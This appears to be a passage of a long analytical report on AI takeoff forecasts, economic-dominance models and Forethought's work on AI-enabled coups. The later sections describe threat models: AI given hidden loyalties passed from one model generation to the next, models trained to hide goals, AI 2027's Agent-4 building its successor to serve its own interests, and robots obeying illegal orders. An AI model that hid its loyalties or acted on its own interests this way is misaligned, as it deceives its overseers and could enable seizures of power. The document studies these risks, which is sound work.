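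Scarce chips also change the earlier arithmetic. Suppose r is 2, but doubling the number of AI researchers produces only 1.41 times as much useful research because they share the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, and the researchers produce it 1.41 times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes as long as the one before, and progress doesn't accelerate even though r is well above 1.

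How far labour can replace computing power is therefore crucial. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of the analysis suggested that companies could easily use more researchers in place of more computing power. Another version, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, suggested that extra researchers were of little use without extra chips. Four companies are a small sample, and none had a workforce anything like OpenBrain's, so the data cannot settle the question for fully automated research.

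Defenders of the explosion reply that better researchers would waste less computing power. *When Decades Become Days*, a critical essay on the scenario by Second Thoughts, works out what a 2,500-fold speed-up would require of them. AI researchers might choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. These gains multiply to 2,500, but Second Thoughts points out that any one of them would be a remarkable achievement.

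The same calculation makes the early part of the scenario look more plausible than the end. A fivefold speed-up would require only that each experiment yield 2.5 times as much learning and use half as much computing power, while the multiplier of 2,000 at superintelligence requires extraordinary gains in every respect. The objection is therefore stronger against an explosion that reaches superintelligence in a few months than against a sharp but limited acceleration.

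Lifland gives two further reasons to expect a fast takeoff. Companies with almost unlimited AI labour could move into research that uses fewer chips, and AI might speed up the design and production of chips. He therefore raised the model's estimate of the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 per cent. He raised the one-year estimate only from 26 to 30 per cent. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to account for the time a company needs to retrain its models before it benefits from better algorithms, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

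### How the forecasts have moved since 2025

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both ways since 2025. In December of that year, its new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031 with Lifland's median assumptions, almost five years later than a comparable version of the old model had. Only a small part of the change came from new evidence about AI:

- **Help from AI before full automation:** about two years of the delay, because the old model exaggerated this help and had wrongly ignored the growing difficulty of research.
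- **Experiments:** about one year, because the old model counted researchers but not the computing power they need.
- **Chips and staff:** about one year, because the forecasters now expected both to grow more slowly.
- **Other estimates:** about one year, mostly from changes to the expected trend in the length of software tasks that AI can do.

The *Irish Examiner* covered the new forecast, which put superintelligence in 2034, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

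Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he cut the length of task he expected an Automated Coder to handle reliably from three years of human work to one. That cut was a judgement about what the milestone requires, so it would have brought his date forward even if AI had improved no faster than he expected.

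*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) found that by August events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, up from the 65 per cent that Lifland and Kokotajlo had calculated in February. The scenario had been right about the growth of AI coding in early 2026 but wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects or given them overwhelming priority. It had also given its fictional company, OpenBrain, better security than real companies had.

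Lifland and colleagues also introduced a simpler way to forecast the Automated Coder, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies already worked twice as fast with AI, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. He thought the gain over normal speed (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028, close to his existing date.

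The result depends on figures that are hard to establish. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a typical fourfold speed-up from AI. Their earlier answers suggest that the gain doubled every three and a half months. If both figures were right, the Automated Coder would arrive in early 2027. An experiment by METR had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might stop them using it. Employees may also overestimate how much time AI saves them.

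The dates moved much more in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. The whole group now expected one in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Less than a year after newspapers had reported a delay, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

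This is a large revision to base mainly on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for the same proportion of the acceleration across that range, it would be speeding progress up by about 1.2 times at the low end, which would be unremarkable, and about 2.4 times at the high end, which would put Anthropic well ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

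Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later when they found mistakes in their model and earlier when AI improved faster than they had expected. These revisions are a reason to distrust any single date from the group, but they also count against the charge that the two simply defend their scenario.

### What the figures on automated research measure

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If these estimates are even roughly accurate, AI went from assisting Anthropic's researchers to leading a substantial part of their work in six months.

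Claude's share of the work does not directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining work would still take 74 per cent of the original time. The true effect could be smaller if Claude led mainly routine projects, or if its projects had to wait for chips. It could be larger if Claude also helped people with the other 74 per cent, or ran useful projects that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

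The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its AI can do difficult work. AI can lead a project that still needs people. In the scenario's June 2027, AI does all of OpenBrain's coding and most of its research, but progress would be half as fast without the remaining human researchers. A company could report that AI led 90 per cent of its research and still be some way from a superhuman AI researcher if that work depended on human judgement.

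Halstead, who works on the forecasts with Lifland and Kokotajlo, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August 2026. In these, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks whose results the testers could check. Research taste matters more to the software intelligence explosion than the amount of code AI writes, because the AI Futures Project expects better taste to drive most of the acceleration once AI has automated coding. Deciding which new line of research deserves a year's work is much harder to test, since nobody learns the right answer until long afterwards.

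None of these figures measures r, so they cannot show whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation. In both cases in the table of doublings, the first doubling takes six months, so measuring only that one would not distinguish them. Telling them apart would require records of how much research and computing power each of several successive doublings took, and only the AI companies have those records.

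## RAND's model of when a lead in AGI becomes lasting

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain stays ahead even after spies steal its best model. A real lead might shrink instead if rivals copied the leader faster than it could advance. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma uses a mathematical model to work out the conditions for each outcome. The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, each a country or an alliance. It assumes AGI will arrive but does not predict when.

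Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback widens until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. The concept depends on whether the lead is growing, unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which depends on the lead's size. A 10 per cent lead could therefore become decisive if it grew every year, but even a tenfold lead would not if it shrank every year. Sytsma leaves open whether a country that far ahead could turn its wealth into political or military control.

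### Four gaps between the blocs

The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in four respects:

- **Technology (Δx):** how much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI supplies it.
- **Deployment (Δz):** how much AI labour the bloc has put to work for each person.
- **Hardware (Δh):** the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI.
- **Capital (Δκ):** other productive assets, such as factories and vehicles, for each person.

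Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 2.3 means ten times and 4.6 means a hundred times. The gap in income per person, Δy, is a weighted sum of three of the others:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the technology gap is 0.4, the deployment gap 0.3 and the capital gap 0.2. The income gap is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55, so the leader's income is about 1.7 times the follower's. Higher productivity also attracts investment. In the "fast capital" version of the model, the capital gap immediately rises to 0.7, the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. The income gap then also rises to 0.7, so the leader's income is about twice the follower's. In the "slow capital" version, the same adjustment takes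 years.

Three equations give the yearly change in the other gaps:

Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if any)

Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 a year |
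| λx | How fast the technology gap closes (if negative) or feeds its own growth (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology improves through using AI widely | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
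| μ | How much a lead in income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If λx is −0.14, for example, the follower's copying alone would halve the technology gap in about five years. The last term in the deployment equation applies only when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. In that case, Δh also replaces Δz in the income equation, because AI can't produce anything without chips to run on.

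Sytsma had some evidence for a few of these ranges. He used the spread of smartphones to estimate how quickly deployment gaps close, and the time companies take to build chip factories and data centres to estimate the speed for hardware. The range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on cloud computing, a few tenths of a per cent of world output, to a wartime effort of 10 per cent. He had no precedent for β or ρ and chose the widest range that seemed sensible.

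### When a lead closes and when it grows

Once the head start is over, φ, ξ and ψ fall to zero, and the result depends on whether copying is stronger than feedback. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only when two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

The first condition for a lead to fade is that copying outweighs self-reinforcement across technology and deployment combined. The second is that copying also outweighs the loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology encourages wider use, which means λxλz must exceed βρ. If the gaps in technology and deployment would each otherwise close at a rate of 0.2 a year, λxλz is 0.04. With feedback strengths of 0.1 each, βρ is 0.01 and the lead fades. With strengths of 0.3 each, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower copies just as fast.

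Sytsma identifies three routes to dominance. One is an intelligence explosion, in which λx is positive because the leader uses its better AI to develop still better AI, for the reasons the AI Futures Project gives. Another is a deployment flywheel, in which technology leaks to the follower and λx is negative, but the leader learns from using AI faster than the follower can copy those lessons.

The third route, hardware reinvestment, applies when chips and data centres are scarce. One might expect scarcity to help the follower, because it limits how much AI the leader can use. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, run more AI, learn more from it and earn still more. If technology isn't self-reinforcing, this loop widens the gap when

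βμ > λx(λh + μ).

The left side measures how strongly income turns into hardware and hardware into better technology. The right side measures how quickly the technology and hardware gaps close, after allowing for reinvestment. Slow capital markets delay the gap's growth on all three routes but do not prevent it. The delay might give a follower more time, but the follower could catch up only if copying or feedback changed.

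### One trajectory

Sytsma built one example to show that dominance does not require self-improving AI. The technology, deployment and hardware gaps would all close at 0.2 a year if left alone. Learning from use is very strong (β = 0.9), and the leader invests heavily in hardware (μ = 0.1). A head start adds 0.5 a year to each gap for six months. Each gap is then 0.25, ignoring feedback during those months and the gradual fading of the head start in the full model. With fast capital, the income gap is 0.5, so the leader's income is 1.65 times the follower's.

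At that point the technology gap loses 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 a year to copying and gains 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 from learning, so it grows by 0.175 a year. The hardware gap gains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 from investment and loses 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so at first it doesn't change. But better technology soon raises the leader's income, which pays for more hardware, and the hardware gap grows too. The table compares the result with a case in which learning is much weaker and everything else is the same.

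| Years after the head start | Leader's income as a multiple of the follower's, β = 0.9 | The same, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 22 | 1.50 |
| 15 | 790 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.8 million | 1.41 |

The threshold is β = 0.2, where βμ and λx(λh + μ) both equal 0.02. A lead of any size grows when β is above 0.2 and fades when it is below.

The figure of 1.8 million is not believable, because the equations put no limit on the ratio of incomes. The gap is the logarithm of that ratio and grows exponentially, so the ratio itself grows faster than exponentially. Sytsma notes that catching up might become easier as the gap widens, since the follower would have more to copy. The gap would then level off, though it could still be very large.

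### 4,000 simulated futures

Nobody knows the true values of the parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table of symbols and simulated 20 years with each set. He ran 500 simulations for each of four head starts with fast capital and another 500 for each with slow capital, 4,000 in all.

| Head start | Lead fades (fast / slow capital) | 100-fold income gap by year 20 (fast / slow capital) |
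|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

The lead fades in close to 20 per cent of runs, however long the head start lasts. In this model, the strength of copying and feedback determines whether a lead grows, and the head start affects only how soon the gap becomes extreme.

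The leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open a 100-fold gap in 20 years from an equal start. With that gap, if the two blocs had equal populations and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its hardware spending in one year would equal the follower's total output over ten years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing technology. These runs took about ten years on average to reach the gap, and the others took longer. Hardware reinvestment accounted for 80 of the remaining runs and the deployment flywheel for two. The flywheel is rare because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of chips, and after that its lead depends on how much hardware it can buy. Sytsma's claim that dominance doesn't require an intelligence explosion is therefore true of his model,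 but the other routes seldom led to extreme dominance.

### Trying to stop the leader

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could prevent the outcome. He took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap and reran them from the moment the leader's income first reached five times the follower's, with some of the values changed. "Full-stack denial" represents tight controls on advanced chips combined with limits on the supplies the leader needs to build more data centres. "Ecosystem containment" represents standards, purchasing rules and other measures that keep the leader's AI out of third countries.

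| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Earlier action worked better. Strong denial succeeded against self-reinforcing technology in about a quarter of runs if the follower began well before the fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that a government that waits for proof of a decisive advantage may be too late to respond effectively.

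The success rates against self-reinforcing technology are low largely because Sytsma assumed the policies would have small effects. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so in a run where λx is 0.30, it falls to 0.24 and the technology gap keeps reinforcing itself. A verified agreement to slow AI research, like the one *AI 2040* proposes, might lower λx much more. The high success rates in the other runs come from only about 80 cases.

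The follower would also need some control over the leader's supplies. Today's export controls work in the opposite direction, because the United States restricts the advanced chips that China can buy. In the model, these restrictions widen the hardware gap.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

The simulations' 50 per cent chance of a 100-fold income gap depends heavily on the range that Sytsma chose for λx. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5 per cent of the runs had a positive λx. Within his other ranges, all of those runs must diverge, because no other force in the model is strong enough to offset a positive λx.

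The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or 78 per cent, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 others, 82 did, or about 5.5 per cent. If p is the chance that technology reinforces itself, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap is about

78% × p + 5.5% × (1 − p).

Sytsma's range makes p 62.5 per cent, which gives his overall figure of 51 per cent. If p were 10 per cent, the same model would give 13 per cent. The simulations can't show which value of p is right, because p is an assumption.

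The top of the range is also questionable. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, which is growth of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast, adding three times the original rate. He also assumed that half of software progress would count towards technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain after others copied its advances. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives about 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5. However, this result is the yearly growth of the technology gap, whereas λx has to be multiplied by the gap to give that growth. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. A λx of 0.5 therefore implies faster growth than Eth and Davidson's estimate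 supports when the gap is larger than 1, and slower growth when it is smaller.

"Divergence" can also describe a modest lead. In about 28 per cent of all runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold by year 20, and the leader's average income in those runs was only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. In the worked example with weak learning, the leader was still 41 per cent ahead after 20 years, although the model would classify that lead as fading. A government concerned with the balance of power over the next two decades would therefore learn little from the classification alone.

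Finally, Sytsma drew each value independently. In practice, a follower that is good at copying technology is probably also good at using it, so the values would tend to be correlated. The simulations support the more limited finding that modest leads can become enormous under a wide range of assumptions, and that self-reinforcing technology makes this far more likely.

### A world without bottlenecks or politics

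The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly. The millionth AI worker adds as much effective labour as the first, and the need for human workers never limits production. This makes deployment a powerful source of growth.

In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption. The effect of a deployment gap on income is then multiplied by

(ηa)^ε ÷ [1 + (ηa)^ε],

where ηa is the amount of AI labour relative to human labour, and ε shows how easily one replaces the other. Perfect replacement corresponds to an ε of 1. If ε is 0.5 and there is as much AI labour as human labour, the deployment gap has half its usual effect. With a hundred times as much AI labour, it has 91 per cent. Imperfect replacement therefore slows divergence at first but matters less as AI takes over.

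That holds only while ε is positive. If some essential tasks still needed people, either by law or because machines could not do them, ε would be negative. At an ε of −1, a hundredfold abundance of AI labour would reduce the effect of a deployment gap to about 1 per cent, because the extra AI would mostly sit idle while people did the remaining tasks. Sytsma's conclusion that dominance survives imperfect replacement does not cover this case.

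The model also leaves out almost all politics. Except in the intervention tests, the follower's relative income collapses over 20 years without the follower forming an alliance, stealing the technology, imposing a blockade or threatening war. Gubrud argued in 1997 that nuclear weapons and the fear of falling behind would prompt such responses. Politics could also help the leader, which might use its wealth to buy up scarce supplies or win over the follower's allies. Sytsma also assumes that AGI does what its operators want, so the model excludes the loss of control that ends the race version of *AI 2027*.

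### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Sytsma's model does not explicitly include trade in goods or services between blocs. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), a speculative essay about how a country might come to dominate without attacking anyone, takes trade into account.

When two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size stays the same. After AGI, a country could use its output to make more AI and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more AI and robots. Davidson expects growth itself to speed up as a result, although he notes that most economists do not. His illustration uses the formula

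Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the country's current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose country A starts with an output of 100 and country B with 50, and k is 0.001. A begins by growing at 10 per cent a year and B at 5 per cent. After five years A's output is 200 and B's is 67, and after nine years they are 1,000 and 91. A has gone from twice B's size to eleven times. The formula makes A's output infinite in year ten, so it can only describe the period before physical limits take effect.

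Trade weakens the argument, because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and grow faster. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson considers this possible for the leader in AI, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent, which is consistent with the ratio of American output to everyone else's going from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

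Davidson doesn't think dependence on trade would prevent a lasting lead, even though no country makes everything it needs and advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. A leader could also break its trade ties gradually and accept slower growth for a while.

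The objection he takes most seriously is copying. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technologies that others had spent decades developing. A country that sells access to its AI lets customers train their own models on the answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. AGI would also be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might direct German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, leaving the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them in Germany.

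To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world if it made a determined effort to block copying, but is unsure whether any country would make that effort. In Sytsma's model, this means he is unsure whether λx would be positive or negative.

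Such a lead might still be temporary, because other countries could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that the leader could make the lead permanent by claiming resources in space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so a country that had 90 per cent of world output and claimed 90 per cent of the rest of that energy would keep its share even after its rivals had equally good technology.

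Davidson also asks whether a single company could do the same. A company that started with $1 trillion of machines and doubled them every month for nine months would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world owns. He expects doubling to take about a year soon after AGI, which would be far too slow, but he thinks monthly doubling is more plausible after a software intelligence explosion. The company would also need to keep its monopoly on the best AI and avoid government intervention throughout.

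### How large the leads are now

A lead of months could matter more if technology advanced faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even gradual progress, without a sudden jump by one project, could let a leader dominate. If AI made technology advance 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth 30 years of progress at the old pace. If it advanced 100 times as fast, a four-month lead would be worth about as much. Countries with a lead of about 30 years have sometimes been able to dominate others. A project could protect its lead by keeping its discoveries secret.

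The argument fails if secrets leak faster too. If research and copying both speed up tenfold, a follower that used to be 30 years behind is three years behind, and neither side has gained. Kokotajlo later decided that one of his key arguments was seriously flawed. Automating research could slow leaks, because fewer people would know the secrets, or speed them up, because a thief who copied the model would get the AI that does the research as well as its results.

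The best evidence on current leads comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each one's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January.

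The lag depends on the ability tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten for earlier models. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on material resembling the public questions, in which case the shorter lags understate how far behind the open models are.

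These lags resemble Sytsma's head starts of 3 to 24 months, but a head start is a period in which the leader gains an extra advantage, while a lag is the age of the follower's technology. The software estimate that Sytsma used can roughly convert a lag into a technology gap. If efficiency doubles every six months, a developer three months behind has software about 70 per cent as efficient as the leader's, a technology gap of 0.35. Head starts in the simulations can produce gaps of up to about 2 before any feedback, so today's lead is towards the lower end.

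The lag has not grown steadily either. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. This suggests that copying has roughly kept pace with the leaders so far. But the gap in ability can widen even if the lag stays constant, because models improve more in three months when progress is faster. Companies may also have better models that they haven't released.

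The hardware gap between the United States and China is much larger, though its size depends on the measure. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

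The gap is smaller when measured by the electrical capacity of all data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts this at 56 gigawatts in the United States and just over 24 in China, a ratio of 2.3. This ratio understates the difference in AI computing, because the totals include ordinary data centres and Huawei's chips do less computing than Nvidia's with the same electricity. The comparison of chip production probably overstates the difference, since Nvidia sells to customers in many countries and Huawei is not China's only source of chips.

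Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the best public models despite their shortage of chips. Hardware would matter more in an economy that relied on AI workers. A country with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many AI workers, and copying the leader's next model would not increase that number.

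## AI-enabled coups and the slower narrowing of power

Sytsma's RAND model treats each bloc as a single actor, so it can show one country outgrowing another but not who would control the AI inside the leading country. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a state, including an established democracy. Other accounts describe power narrowing over years without a coup, and in one of them this can happen without anyone wanting power.

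### Why rulers have needed other people

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group. Tom Davidson describes two main types in an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers suddenly use their troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the limits on their own power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020.

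Both types depend on other people's cooperation. Davidson follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers don't want to fight their own colleagues and therefore side with whoever they expect to win. A minority of the army can succeed if the majority believes the outcome is already decided. Once in power, the new rulers still need the country to function. In Ghana, one military government handed power back to a more democratic one because so many people were unhappy with how the country was doing.

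Forethought applies this reasoning to the whole state. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to produce goods, and any of them can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Gubrud made the argument about soldiers in 1997. A ruler with AI that could do all these jobs would not need anyone's cooperation. The AI would also weaken resistance after a coup, since a general strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped carry out the coup.

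Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI company might be able to run a replacement workforce of 1 to 10 billion copies of a system equivalent to a human worker. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, about five times as many as a full-time employee, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes AI that needs no more computation than a human brain. A workforce of that size might run short of resources such as laboratories and factories.

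### Three risk factors

Forethought's first risk factor is AI that openly obeys one leader. Suppose a government buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settles which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. A leader could ask for such obedience without raising suspicion, because the head of state often formally commands the armed forces. Today's military AI already follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to its operators. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might allow the armed forces to program robots to do whatever the president ordered.

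AI could also have a hidden loyalty, serving one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company would be best placed to create one. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, but this deception is basic and easy to discover. Creating it also takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. If AI did most of the company's research, there would be fewer colleagues to notice. The executive could tell one generation of AI to build the loyalty into the next, which could pass it on until a successor controlled weapons for the army. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 similarly designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's own interests.

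Exclusive access to the strongest AI could help a plotter even in a country that had automated neither its army nor its civil service, by providing better strategic advice, more persuasive messages and stronger cyber capabilities than anyone trying to stop the coup would have. Forethought expects access to narrow both across companies and within them. Fewer companies will be able to afford the best models, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Within each company, fewer employees will be able to use the most dangerous models, but a chief executive or a president may insist on an exemption. In April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, so outsiders might not know that insiders had stronger AI.

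Different people are placed to exploit different risk factors. A head of state has legal authority over the armed forces and can demand obedience openly. A company executive has no such authority but can influence how the AI is built. Senior officers and officials may have clearance to use cyber or planning systems closed to everyone else. The risk factors also reinforce one another. An executive whose research AI obeys every order could use it to create hidden loyalties, and a large technical lead would make those loyalties harder for an auditor to find.

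### Danger before AGI

Forethought's threshold for these scenarios is AI that surpasses the top human experts in fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. Such AI does not have to be AGI, since it could still be poor at writing novels or practising medicine. Forethought wrote in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

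How general the AI must be depends on how it is used. To replace a civil service, AI would have to do nearly everything officials do, which is close to AGI. An army could automate much of its fighting with narrower systems, since combat robots don't need to do other government work. Exclusive access to AI may require the least generality, because an advantage in hacking or political strategy could reduce the number of accomplices a plotter needs, even if people still do everything else.

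The period of danger before AGI might be short. Forethought expects that once AI can automate AI research, all the abilities on its list may appear around the same time. If progress is slower and uneven, a government could face years in which AI is superhuman at cyber operations but cannot run a ministry.

### Claude Mythos and exclusive access

Events in 2026 partly tested the claim about exclusive access. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos in April but did not release it to the public because it could become a powerful tool for hackers. Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) noted that a preview version had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating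 system and web browser. Mythos was a general-purpose model, but its skill in cybersecurity was enough for Anthropic to restrict it.

Anthropic shared the preview through Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. It began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The US government also had early access, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). In June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a version designed to block responses in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. In August, it made the successor model, Mythos 5, available to customers through its security product, according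 to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

Access did not widen for everyone. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes temporary US export restrictions in June that essentially barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Before launching Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September, Anthropic reportedly let US testing organisations, but not the UK's AI Security Institute, examine the model. The institute had helped test Anthropic's earlier models before their release.

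These events support Forethought's prediction that developers would keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public. They also show that one company, or one government, can decide which foreign institutions may use or examine a leading model. They are much weaker evidence that a handful of people could monopolise such a model, because about 200 organisations had been invited to use the preview by the summer, and any of them could have warned others about what it could do.

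The advantage may also have been brief. Willison expected similar capabilities to spread before long. In October, Epoch AI estimated a cybersecurity lag for open-weight models that was about as long as the time since Anthropic had announced Mythos. If the estimate applies to Mythos, anyone could download a comparable model by late 2026.

Such a delay would matter more if AI research accelerated. The Mythos release also reveals little about access inside the company, where a few people might use newer or less restricted models without outsiders knowing.

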